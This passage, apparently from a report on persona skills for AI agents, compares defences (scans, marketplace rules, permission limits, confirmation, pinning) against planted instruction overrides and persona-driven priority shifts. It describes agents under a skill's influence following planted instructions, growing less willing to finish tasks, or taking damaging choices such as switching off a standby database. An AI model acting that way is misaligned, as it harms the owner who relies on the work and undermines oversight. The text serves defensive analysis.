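Anthropic offers a similar scan to organisations on its Enterprise plan. Since 2 October 2026, the scan has been on by default for those that hadn't chosen a setting. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains that the scan doesn't cover skills that were already installed and won't catch "a skill that behaves in ways you didn't intend without being malicious", a description that fits a careless persona well.

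One marketplace rule, OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, does ban digital twins, fake personas and other tools that people use "to impersonate or mislead". A skill that opens with a notice that it isn't Musk might comply, depending on how strictly moderators read the rule. The rule protects the person being imitated and anyone the imitation might deceive. A skill based on a fictional founder with the same decision rules would impersonate nobody, but it could be just as dangerous to the shop.

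### Which effects each measure can stop

| Measure | How it works | Against overrides | Against priority shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, safety principles and checklists | Add text to the context | Partial, since the model may ignore them | Partial, if they mention the right priority |
| Guardian | Replaces the skill's text | Good against most planted instructions tested | Untested, and probably weak |
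| Permission limits | Block actions | Strong for blocked actions | Only if the harmful choice needs a blocked action |
| Enforced confirmation | Pauses actions | Strong if the owner reads the question | Only for actions that trigger a question |
| Pinning | Keeps the reviewed text | Prevents new instructions in updates | Prevents new priorities in updates, but not in content from elsewhere |

Hierarchy training and activation capping change the model itself, so they count as neither added text nor blocked actions. The file protection tested on OpenClaw counts as added text because it was only an instruction to the agent. L3M's publishing rule, by contrast, holds even if the agent tries to break it.

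None of these measures is aimed at voice changes, which are usually what the user wanted. Permission limits don't help when an agent becomes less willing to do its task. They can stop it from acting but can't make it finish the job, so the owner has to check the work.

A shift in the agent's priorities within permitted actions is the hardest effect to catch, because the agent breaks no rule and each choice may look reasonable by itself. The owner can turn some unstated priorities into limits, for example by locking the standby database, but can't list everything the shop depends on.

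For the rest, the owner could repeat part of the two-by-two test during real work. Before the agent changes anything, the same model would plan the job once with the founder skill and once without it, and the owner would review only the actions unique to the plan made with the skill. This would roughly double the amount of planning. Some differences would be due to chance, and the comparison would miss any bad choice the model also makes without the persona. But the owner's list would probably include "switch off the standby database" alongside the test environment.
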